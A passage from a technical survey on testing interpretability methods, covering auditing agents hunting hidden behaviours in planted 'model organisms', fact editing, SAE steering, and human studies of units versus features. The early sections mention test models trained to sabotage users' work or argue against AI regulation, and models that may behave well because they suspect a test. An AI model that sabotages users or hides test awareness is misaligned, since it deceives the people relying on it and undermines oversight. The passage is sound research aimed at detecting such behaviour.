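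The best case for SAEs involved a model that argues against regulating AI. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which listed latents about AI governance and criticism of government. But this was one of 672 combinations of a model and a tool, so a few large jumps could be due to chance. The model was also one of the 12 the researchers had used to tune the tools. And with two of the tools that only collect responses, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations.

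AuditBench has no normal models and doesn't penalize the agent for wrong guesses, so it can't detect the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. Anthropic included normal models in another blind game. A human auditor working with an AI agent examined five models, three that would sabotage their users' work and two that were harmless, and had to identify the saboteurs.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

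The main objection to these tests is that a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues raised this objection about their own triggers, because this kind of training tends to link the trigger unusually strongly to the wrong label.

Experiments on language models now provide good evidence for the objection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 test models, each trained for one narrow purpose. Comparing a model's activations with those of the original model was enough to reveal what the training was about, even when the models processed unrelated text. An agent given this information identified the purpose much better than agents that saw only outputs. The traces were so strong that they masked those of ordinary chat training, which suggests that a natural fault would be much harder to see.

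How easily a tool finds a behaviour also depends on the training method that produced the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared models that showed the same behaviour equally strongly but were trained in different ways, and an activation oracle's success varied widely between them. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant variance, because part of the score reflects the training method rather than the tool.

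Karvonen and colleagues report results that support the same conclusion. They chose their three tools because each had helped investigators find planted behaviours, but none helped with natural ones.

One reply is that an easy test is still useful if a tool fails it. The 2024 competition report defends planted triggers as a basic sanity check, and a method that can't reveal an artificially strong fault seems unlikely to reveal a weaker one. On this view, the objection applies much more to successes than to failures. However, Casper and colleagues doubted that failing their benchmark was strong evidence against a tool, since the benchmark covers only 12 triggers and a single multiple-choice format.

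Another reply is to make the test models more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends judging a test model by several signs of realism as well as by whether it shows the intended behaviour. These signs were correlated with how easily auditing methods could find the behaviour, but that doesn't show that realism caused the difference. Developers could also train models to score well on these signs without making them more realistic in other ways.

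Researchers could also study natural behaviours instead of planted ones, as Karvonen and colleagues did. But then they can only include causes that they can confirm by editing the prompt, and anyone who can run the model could find those without an interpretability tool. Interpretability is most useful for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on questions with checkable answers is still a bad sign for the harder ones. That seems right, although a tool could be good at detecting such a suspicion and bad at predicting the effect of an edit.

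### Separating the explanation from the investigator

Success also depends on who is investigating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in other fields, or the other way around. If the more skilled investigators happen to receive the explanation, it will look better than it is.

Random assignment solves that problem, and so does using the same AI agent in every condition. But neither shows whether a different investigator would benefit as much. AuditBench gave its agent simpler versions of the three best techniques, in which the agent had to write the prompts itself. With these, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have the target continue raw text, it never tried. The basic technique was the same in both versions, so most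 of the difference of 16 to 23 points must come from how well someone used it. A more capable agent might also benefit more from SAEs.

A very capable investigator may not need the explanation, which creates the opposite problem. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool that describes activations in words had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool's suggestions may well have been correct, but it would get no credit for them under the formula.

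If the investigators in the umbrella experiment fail, AuditBench's second test suggests a way to tell whether the fault is theirs or the explanation's. The researcher can show the feature visualizations to someone who knows about the umbrella. If that person can't see an umbrella either, the visualizations are at fault. If the person does see one, the researcher should also show them visualizations from a normal network, since people who expect an umbrella may see one in those too.

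## Editing and steering the model as a test

If an investigator understands which part of InceptionV1 makes it answer "pug" when a photograph contains an umbrella, they should be able to change that part so that the model labels those photographs correctly and otherwise behaves as before. Many researchers check their own claims this way, by changing the component they think is responsible for a behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. A harder test, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems, is whether explanations of mechanisms can help engineers reach their goals better than methods that treat the model as a black box.

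### Three measurements of an edit

An edit that stopped InceptionV1 from ever answering "pug" would prevent false "pug" labels but also make the model mislabel real pugs, so a test has to measure more than whether the edit fixes the targeted error.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used three scores to evaluate edits to facts in language models. Suppose an engineer wants a model to complete "Paris is located in" with "Italy" instead of "France". Let p be the probability of "Italy" before the edit and q the probability after it.

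- Success on the target is (q − p) / (1 − p), measured on the original prompt.
- Generalization is the same formula, measured on rewordings such as "Paris is situated in".
- Damage elsewhere is 1 − |q − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|), measured on similar subjects whose answer should stay the same, such as "Marseille is located in".

The best score on all three is 1. If the edit raises "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.90 for Paris, its success score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. If it also raises "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.50 for Marseille, its damage score is only 0.51.

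The third score covers only facts close to the edited one. An edit could score well on it and still make the model worse at arithmetic, so a thorough test would also need to sample unrelated tasks.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues asked whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps people change it. To locate facts, they used causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It has three steps:

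1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal activations. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one position in the text and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carry information about the fact.

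tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and then edited each fact in nine layers. They mainly used ROME, also from Meng and colleagues, which changes the weights of a single layer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better in layers with a larger tracing effect.

The size of a fact's tracing effect in a layer barely predicted whether editing that layer would succeed. In layer 6, which ROME uses by default because tracing effects are large there on average, the correlation between the two was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

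ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly how badly edits to the last layer work. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance was still unexplained.

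Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On average over many facts, tracing and editing both pointed to the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. This is compatible with the earlier result of Hase and colleagues, who found no relationship for individual facts. Even on average, the layers from the two methods overlapped but didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

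*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) suggests that tracing does so badly on individual facts partly because the layer it picks can change with the wording. Tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. These are only a few examples, but an edit has to work for every wording, so a layer that is right for only one isn't much help.

### What the mismatch means

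Editing may be a poor test of whether someone has found where a model represents something. The best evidence for this is in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025). The paper starts with a published method that makes a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The method chooses the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. With the method's own edit, these heads worked far better than random ones, which looks like strong evidence that the model represents truthfulness in them.

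Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as training with no restriction on which heads could change, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits matched the unrestricted training. None of those five heads had activations that were especially good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

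A successful edit shows that a location can control the behaviour, but many other locations may be able to control it too. The original comparison with random heads was misleading because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit, so heads that scored badly in the selection were likely to get a poor edit as well. This is one behaviour in one model, but one counterexample is enough to show that we can't safely infer a behaviour's location from a successful edit.

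Hase and colleagues favour the other reading, that tracing doesn't provide the kind of understanding editing needs. Tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt, but an editor needs to know where a change will most reliably alter the output. These places can differ because each layer adds its results to a running total, so a change in one layer may override what several others have added. They summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

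The two readings are compatible, and both seem right, but the second limits what the study shows about understanding in general. A tracing effect identifies a location, but not how the layer computes its result or how later layers use it. Olah and colleagues knew much more about the dog-face circuit, including which pathways inhibit each other. The study is strong evidence that tracing doesn't help people choose a layer to edit, but only weak evidence that a fuller account wouldn't help. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

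### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. The usual method is to add a multiple of some direction d to a layer's activations:

new activations = old activations + α × d

Steering a model along the direction of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge should make it start to write about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents.

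They gave each method two tasks. In detection, it had to tell whether a text contained the concept, including texts that used a related word in a different sense. In steering, it had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

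steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give a score of 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model keep repeating "bridge".

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
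| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen for its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a direction trained to detect the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, steered the model best. SAE latents did much worse than prompting, and also worse than the simple difference between averages.

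The two SAE rows are the most relevant to activation prediction. Choosing latents by how well their activations tracked the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The contrast is sharper for the linear probe, which has one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores.

However, the detection task was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using the model. Wu and colleagues also accept that the labels partly caused the SAEs' poor results, because automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

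### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs had done badly because researchers were choosing the wrong latents. They gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most according to the model's own weights:

- The input score is the share of the tokens activating the latent most strongly that are also among these 20.
- The output score measures how much more likely the model becomes to write one of the 20 when the latent is turned up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

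One latent was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Turning it up had no visible effect at first, and then made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Latents like the first were common in early layers, and latents like the second were common in late layers.

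On *AxBench*'s concepts, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and got steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers of the larger Gemma model. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But they used a different language model as the judge, and their own scores without filtering were already 0.293 and 0.387. Compared with those, filtering improved steering by a factor of about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. That improvement is real, but comparing the filtered scores with the published ones for prompting and LoRA favors the SAEs, because filtering removes the concepts whose latents fail, while the published scores are averages over all the concepts.

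Arad and colleagues conclude that what activates a latent is a poor guide to how well it steers. Their input score measures whether a latent responds to the same words it promotes, so it doesn't quite test this conclusion. A latent could have a low input score and still have activations that are easy to predict.

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* gives more direct evidence, because it measures interpretability by how accurately a language model predicts when latents are active. It compares 90 SAEs trained on three language models. The rank correlation between this score and steering performance was 0.298 (Kendall's τ), so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The association was clearest among the SAEs with the fewest active latents (0.54) and absent among those with the most.

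The same study introduced a way to choose latents without knowing what they represent, and it was the most successful rule in the study. The method increases one latent at a time and measures how much this changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, choosing latents this way raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when choosing by output score. Some of the gain from the new method may come from keeping the best-performing group of latents for each SAE.

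### Whether activation prediction can still help

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives evidence for choosing latents by their activations. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with topic tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the latents whose activations most closely matched a tag. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though worse than prompting.

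Their full method also used Arad and colleagues' output score, but they were surprised to find that leaving it out made only a modest difference. The tags were simpler than the old labels, and prompting also worked better with them, so part of the improvement comes from easier concepts. But simpler tags can't explain why the chosen latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels. Close agreement between a latent's activity and a topic that people recognize seems to be some evidence about the latent's effects.

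*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the limits of this evidence by giving AI agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and having them search 131,072 latents for the one that represented it best. The agents could write any text and see which latents were active, but they couldn't try steering. The best agent score for distinguishing the concept from similar texts was 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 for latents chosen by experts. The best agent score for steering was only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' latents. Some of the experts' latents came from a public list of good latents for steering, which may explain part of this gap.

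Some methods steer with many latents at once, ranking them by how differently they respond to examples of wanted and unwanted text and using the top hundred or so. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of the 32 mixtures they tried did better than the original hundred. A few would do so by luck if the lower-ranked latents were about equally useful, so this mainly shows that the ranking provides little information below the top 50. Including latents whose directions resembled those of the top ones improved average success in every comparison, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points.

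Activation prediction seems useful for narrowing a hundred thousand latents to a few candidates with accurate labels. Choosing among them requires increasing each one's activation and reading what the model writes.

### Successful edits and correct explanations

An edit can succeed without anyone understanding the model. In fine-tuning, an engineer supplies examples of the desired behaviour and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model produces it. The engineer doesn't need to know what any weight does. The trained edits to random attention heads are an example, since training changed the behaviour through whichever heads it was allowed to adjust.

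Someone can be right about what a component does and still fail to change the model's output by editing it, because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer causes another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for many individual attention heads in later layers, although the compensation was usually incomplete.

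Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score for the next word "Paris". A researcher who has measured this correctly removes the head and expects the score to fall by 2. The prediction is wrong even though the measurement was right, because later components add back 1.5 points and the score falls by only 0.5.

Even an edit in the right place can fail because of how the model produces its answer. Park and Jo found that such edits worked well when the new answer was a single token, but much less well in diffusion models when it was longer. These models fill in a long answer over several passes, and the editing method computed the edit only for the first pass, when the whole answer is still blank. Including partly filled answers when computing the edit restored much of the performance.

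### Predicting the result of an edit in advance

An edit's success or failure is more informative if researchers write down what they expect before making the edit. This prevents them from making up an explanation afterwards for whichever edit worked. It also lets them test predictions about the edit's effects on behavior other than the target.

Return to the silver cars that InceptionV1 labels "pug". An investigator blames the dog-face unit and proposes to weaken the weights that carry information about cars into it. Before making the edit, the investigator could register these predictions:

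- At least 80 of 100 mislabelled cars will get a correct label.
- Accuracy on real dogs will fall by less than one percentage point.
- Edits of the same size to other units in the layer will correct fewer than 10 of the cars.

Confirming the first prediction alone proves little, since fine-tuning could achieve the same result. Testing the third would have exposed the problem in the truthfulness experiment, where edits to random heads worked just as well. For the same reason, the comparison should use the best edit that training can find for each of the other units, not just a copy of the investigator's edit.

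Like forecasts of outputs, the investigator's predictions need a baseline. It can come from a second person who makes the same predictions after seeing the network's labels and the results of some earlier edits, but no explanation of the circuit. If the investigator's predictions are off by 4 percentage points on average and the second person's by 5, the explanation has added very little, however well the edit works. If the second person's are off by 20, the investigator has learned a lot from the explanation about what the unit does in the network.

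Scoring an investigator's predictions about an edit, rather than the edit's success, also accounts for compensation, in which other units become more active when one is removed. Even if removing a unit fails to change the model's behavior much, the investigator can have correctly predicted that result and named the units that would compensate.

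## Whether null results for single units extend to features and circuits

Most of the disappointing results on activation prediction come from tests of single units. Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no gain from scale in nine vision networks, acknowledge that their approach assumes each unit's activation represents one feature. They defend the assumption by noting that people scored above chance, but add that this doesn't rule out other arrangements. If the assumption is wrong, people may fail to predict a unit because it mixes several features, each of which they could have predicted on its own.

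### A unit that mixes two features

Suppose a layer has two units and represents two features, dog faces and car fronts. A dog face moves the activations in the direction (1, 1)/√2, which is about (0.71, 0.71). A car front moves them in the direction (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71). (These are activations before the step that replaces negative totals with zero.) The reading for each feature is a weighted sum of the two activations:

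dog reading = 0.71 × unit 1 + 0.71 × unit 2

car reading = 0.71 × unit 1 − 0.71 × unit 2

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog reading | Car reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Car front | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1's activation is 0.71 for both the dog image and the car image, so nobody can do better than chance at choosing which of the two activates it more. If the task is instead to choose the image with the higher dog reading, anyone given the explanation "dog faces" will be right every time. Failing the test on unit 1 would therefore be no evidence that people can't understand what this layer represents.

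A test with extreme images would hide the mixing. Unit 1 is most active on photographs that contain both features, such as a dog leaning out of a car. Someone who has seen nine of those will easily choose a tenth over a photograph of a bridge, and may conclude that the unit responds to dogs in cars. People can therefore score well above chance on a unit that mixes features, so their scores are weak evidence that features correspond to single units.

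### More features than units

Nothing is in superposition in this example, because two features at right angles fit exactly into two units. If the layer also represents grass, in the direction (1, 0), a photograph of a lawn gives activations of (1, 0), so its dog reading is 0.71 even though it contains no dog. With three features in two units, no choice of directions can keep all the readings separate.

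An SAE can still do better than a single reading, because it tries to account for the whole set of activations with as few features as possible. The activations (1, 0) could come from grass at strength 1, or from a dog and a car at strength 0.71 each:

0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71) ≈ (1, 0)

Because the SAE is penalised for using many latents, it represents the activations with one grass latent rather than with a dog latent and a car latent. This is correct for the lawn, but wrong for a photograph that contains a faint dog and a faint car. An SAE can therefore undo superposition only if the features that share units rarely appear together.

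Units can mix features even without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a language model with one unit that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. If the unit is on for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is on for two of the features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimizes the loss, so it favours the mixed unit.

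Bricken and colleagues had tried to prevent mixing by training models to keep very few units active, but the units still weren't easy to interpret. One hope behind the nine-network study was that larger networks would have cleaner units just because they have more of them, and this result is a reason to doubt that.

### People's scores on units and on learned directions

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether people find features easier than units. The study ran the two-choice task on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and analysed the answers of 392 people. Half of the participants worked on units and the other half on directions across many units.

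The directions came from non-negative matrix factorization. Like an SAE, it rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, but it allows no negative numbers. For each of 80 units per network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated the unit most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on them. They kept one direction per unit, whichever was most often the strongest of the ten. Ideally, that direction represented one of the things mixed together in the unit.

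They also found a shortcut in the original task. If a unit responds to fish scales, its strongly activating references are all fish and its weakly activating ones might all be dogs, so people can sort the query images by animal without noticing scales. In the second and third experiments, the researchers took the weakly activating references from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from the closest broader category with enough images.

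| Experiment | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with the directions in all three experiments. The advantage on ResNet-50 grew from about 5 points to about 9 when the shortcut was harder to use. After looking through the trials, the researchers thought they had only partly removed the shortcut.

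In the matched-category experiments, there was no significant difference between the units of ResNet-50 and VGG16. With learned directions, however, ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher, a significant difference. Colin and colleagues think ResNet-50 has more superposition, because its directions were spread over more units, and that testing its units one at a time hides how understandable it is. Two networks are too few to establish that explanation, but the result shows that comparing units can miss a difference between features.

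Directions that are easy to predict would be less interesting if the network hardly used them. Colin and colleagues therefore estimated how sensitive the network's output was to each unit and each direction. Units and directions did not differ significantly in ResNet-50, and directions mattered slightly more in VGG16. These estimates come from gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, so they are weaker evidence than changing the activations and rerunning the network.

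### Directions scored by machine

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues found a similar advantage without testing people. They studied 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used K-means to group images with similar activations and took the centre of each group as a direction. They then simulated the two-choice task with a program that chose whichever query image was more similar to one of the references.

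The program predicted the directions better than the units at every level of difficulty, including tests that used only images from near the middle of the activation range. The human experiments used images from close to the extremes, so this study is a useful complement to them. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by category, so part of what K-means found may be fairly simple.

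The program is a rough substitute for a person. Its main similarity measure, LPIPS, agreed only moderately with human judgments of individual units when Zimmermann and colleagues later tested it. Klindt and colleagues found that it matched people's answers reasonably well only in early layers, so they restricted most of their analysis to one early layer.

They also tried the rotation from the dog and car example on real units, by adding the standardized activations of two units at a time. Most sums had less coherent top images than the better of the two units alone, but a good fraction had more coherent ones. The units with the least coherent images had the most room for improvement. With 256 units there are 32,640 pairs, so the best results are probably partly due to luck. Still, one would expect this pattern if some features were shared between units.

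Directions also score better than units in networks with random weights. Klindt and colleagues suggest that even untrained networks have some useful structure. Any method that groups similar activations may also tend to group similar pictures, whether or not the network has learned anything. Either way, better scores for directions don't show that researchers have found features the network learned in training. Random-network controls raise the same problem for SAEs in language models.

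Other comparisons with units mostly give similar results, though the methods vary. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that units in AlexNet, an older image classifier, are less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that SAE latents scored better on automated measures of interpretability than directions found by other methods.

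In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the researchers rated 162 units and SAE latents from a small language model, using examples from across each one's activation range, and found the latents substantially more interpretable. Using the whole range avoids the main weakness of the two-choice task. But the rater didn't have to predict anything, and with only one rater, we can't know whether other people would agree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends measuring how consistently different people interpret the same explanation.

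### A layer with little room to improve

The main evidence against an advantage for features comes from the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which estimates how well people would do on the two-choice task. Zimmermann and colleagues used it to compare a network's original layer with two kinds of SAE. They report no systematic difference in the main text of their paper on the score, but the results in the appendix are more mixed.

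The first comparison used a layer of InceptionV1 whose units already had an average MIS of 0.912, and both kinds of SAE scored about the same as the units. The second used a layer of ResNet-50 whose units averaged 0.854. Ordinary SAEs with ten times as many latents as the layer had units scored between 0.892 and 0.922, depending on how strongly training penalized the use of many latents. The highest score is almost halfway from 0.854 to a perfect score.

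InceptionV1 had the highest average MIS of all 835 networks in the study, so a large improvement was unlikely there. The null result may mean only that this layer's units were already easy to match by their top images. Two layers are too few to show how often SAEs help, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. But their results don't support the general claim that SAE latents are no easier to predict than units.

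### SAE latents in newer vision models

More recent experiments have tested people on SAE latents. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on six vision transformers and replaced the two-choice task with two harder ones, in which people can't succeed by eliminating a wrong option. Participants saw a feature visualization made with MACO, nine natural exemplars, and heatmaps showing where the latent was active on each exemplar. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph, while others described what it represented.

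The researchers chose the photographs for the clicking task at random, one from each of 559 categories, instead of using the usual extremes. For each photograph, they tested the three latents that mattered most to the model's prediction. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click, the median scores ranged from 71 to 86. People can therefore learn something about where these latents are active, even on photographs not chosen to be easy.

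The study didn't test units, so it can't show that SAEs made the models easier to understand. But it did compare features across six models. Two were ordinary classifiers, and the other four, including CLIP and DINOv2, were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. All four foundation models scored lower than the classifier of the same size. The correlation between accuracy at classifying photographs and the clicking score was −0.48, which wasn't significant. So more capable models didn't have more understandable features in this study, much as larger networks didn't have more understandable units in the nine-network study.

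With only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 to count as significant, so this null result is weak on its own. The lower scores of the foundation models are stronger evidence. People were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's latents than of any other model's, but they had the lowest scores when they had to say where DINOv2's latents were active.

Many other studies of vision SAEs rely on ratings or automatic measures. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at visualizations of SAE latents and units and judged whether each was interpretable, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The confidence people had in DINOv2 shows why such answers can't replace a prediction test.

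Automatic measures have the separate problem of disagreeing with one another. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the simulation score from language models to images by having a captioning model describe each patch of a photograph. They checked this score in a user study and compared it with standard measures of SAE quality, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations and how similar its directions are to each other. The standard measures did not correlate with the simulation score or with one another.

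Campbell and Fiske would regard this as a failure of convergent evidence if all these measures are meant to capture how understandable a latent is. Some of them probably shouldn't be interpreted that way. Reconstruction error, for instance, measures how much information the SAE loses, and an SAE could reconstruct its input perfectly with latents that nobody can describe.

### Why circuits need a different test

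A claim about a circuit is about how its parts combine, so people's scores at predicting each part's activations can't show whether it is true. For instance, the AND and XOR networks differed only in how they combined the same two units.

A circuit can also be easy to describe even if people can't predict its units' activations. In the dog and car example, a unit in the next layer could multiply each of the two units' activations by 0.71, add the results and subtract 0.5. For a car front, the first layer replaces the −0.71 with zero, so the total is 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.5, or about 0. A dog face gives about 0.5, with or without a car. "Add the two units and subtract a constant to detect dogs" correctly describes this step, although nobody can beat chance at telling whether a dog or a car activates unit 1 more.

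Bricken and colleagues list three things that a good set of features should allow people to do:

- describe what activates each feature, on a diverse range of inputs
- describe the effect of each feature on later layers, in a way that fits with what activates it
- account for a large share of what the layer does

Activation prediction tests only whether an account correctly describes when each part is active. An account of a circuit depends at least as much on getting the connections between parts right and including every part that matters.

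One way to test an account of a circuit is to build the circuit from it. InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves at particular angles. According to *Curve Detectors*, researchers chose to study these units partly because artificial curves are easy to generate, and because a curve detector seems only a small step beyond the edge detectors that nearly everyone accepts. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how earlier units combine to detect curves, then used the same ideas to write the weights of a small artificial network by hand. The hand-built units had activations close to those of the real units on synthetic curves with a range of angles and radii.

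Writing the weights of a curve detector by hand is a much more demanding test than choosing between two photographs. A person who knows only that a unit responds to curves can pass the two-choice task but can't write those weights. Checking that the hand-built units match the real ones on curves still only compares activations, and the rest of InceptionV1 also depends on how these units respond to everything else. To test that, researchers can remove the real units, put the hand-built ones in their place, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns.

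The curve detectors are single units, so features do sometimes line up with units. A researcher who dismissed all single units because of superposition would miss one of the best-understood circuits in any vision network.

For language models, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to the answer "Austin". To check this, they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

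This check tests a connection between features, which no score for a single feature can do. A researcher who knew only what activates the Texas features could not tell whether the model used them to choose the capital or had memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement of how often the method was useful, not the probability that a given graph is correct, and they didn't compare their insights with what they could have worked out without a graph. They also had to label the features, partly by reading the text that activates them most. If those labels are wrong, a graph can have the right connections and still be misleading.

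SAE latents may also be the wrong parts for building circuits. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes tasks in which researchers already know an intermediate quantity the model has to compute. Its results cast doubt on how useful SAEs are for isolating these quantities.

The experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann, Colin and their colleagues showed people one unit or feature at a time, so they provide no evidence on whether circuit explanations help. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same descriptions of features, but show only one group how the features are connected. Both groups would then predict the model's output after an intervention, such as turning off the Texas features. If the group that saw the connections did no better, the connections would have added nothing that people could use, even if every arrow in the diagram was correct.

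### Flaws in the tests carry over

A low score for units doesn't necessarily mean that features would score low too, but the reasons for distrusting a unit's score usually apply to features as well. A two-choice test of an SAE latent has the same weaknesses as a two-choice test of a unit if it uses the same kinds of images and the same baseline.

The choice of baseline can change which network looks better. On the original task, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues found baselines of 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer when the references were uninformative. The transformer's score is about 26 points above its baseline, while ResNet-50's is 23 points above. A comparison between an SAE and the layer it was trained on could be misleading in the same way, because the wrong image may be easier to eliminate for latents than for units,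 or the reverse.

A flawed task can hide an advantage as well as create one. In the ResNet-50 experiments, the difference between units and directions almost doubled after the researchers matched the categories of the references, so anyone who had run only the original task would have underestimated how much the directions helped.

Relying on extreme inputs is a problem for latents too. Chiaburu and colleagues used a simulation score for which half the test photographs come from those that activate the latent most and the other half are chosen at random. The score can therefore miss a latent's weaker responses, just as it can miss a unit's. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a function's extremes don't determine its other values, and nothing in their proof excludes latents.

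Researchers hope that SAE latents are less likely than single units to have a second meaning at lower activations. That may be true, but the test should check it, and using only strong activations means assuming it.

### The case for extending the null results

Failures with units should arguably lower our confidence in features. Researchers usually explain a latent the same way they explain a unit, by showing or summarizing the inputs that activate it most. If people can't predict a unit's activations from such an explanation, the method of explanation may be at fault and may fail for latents too.

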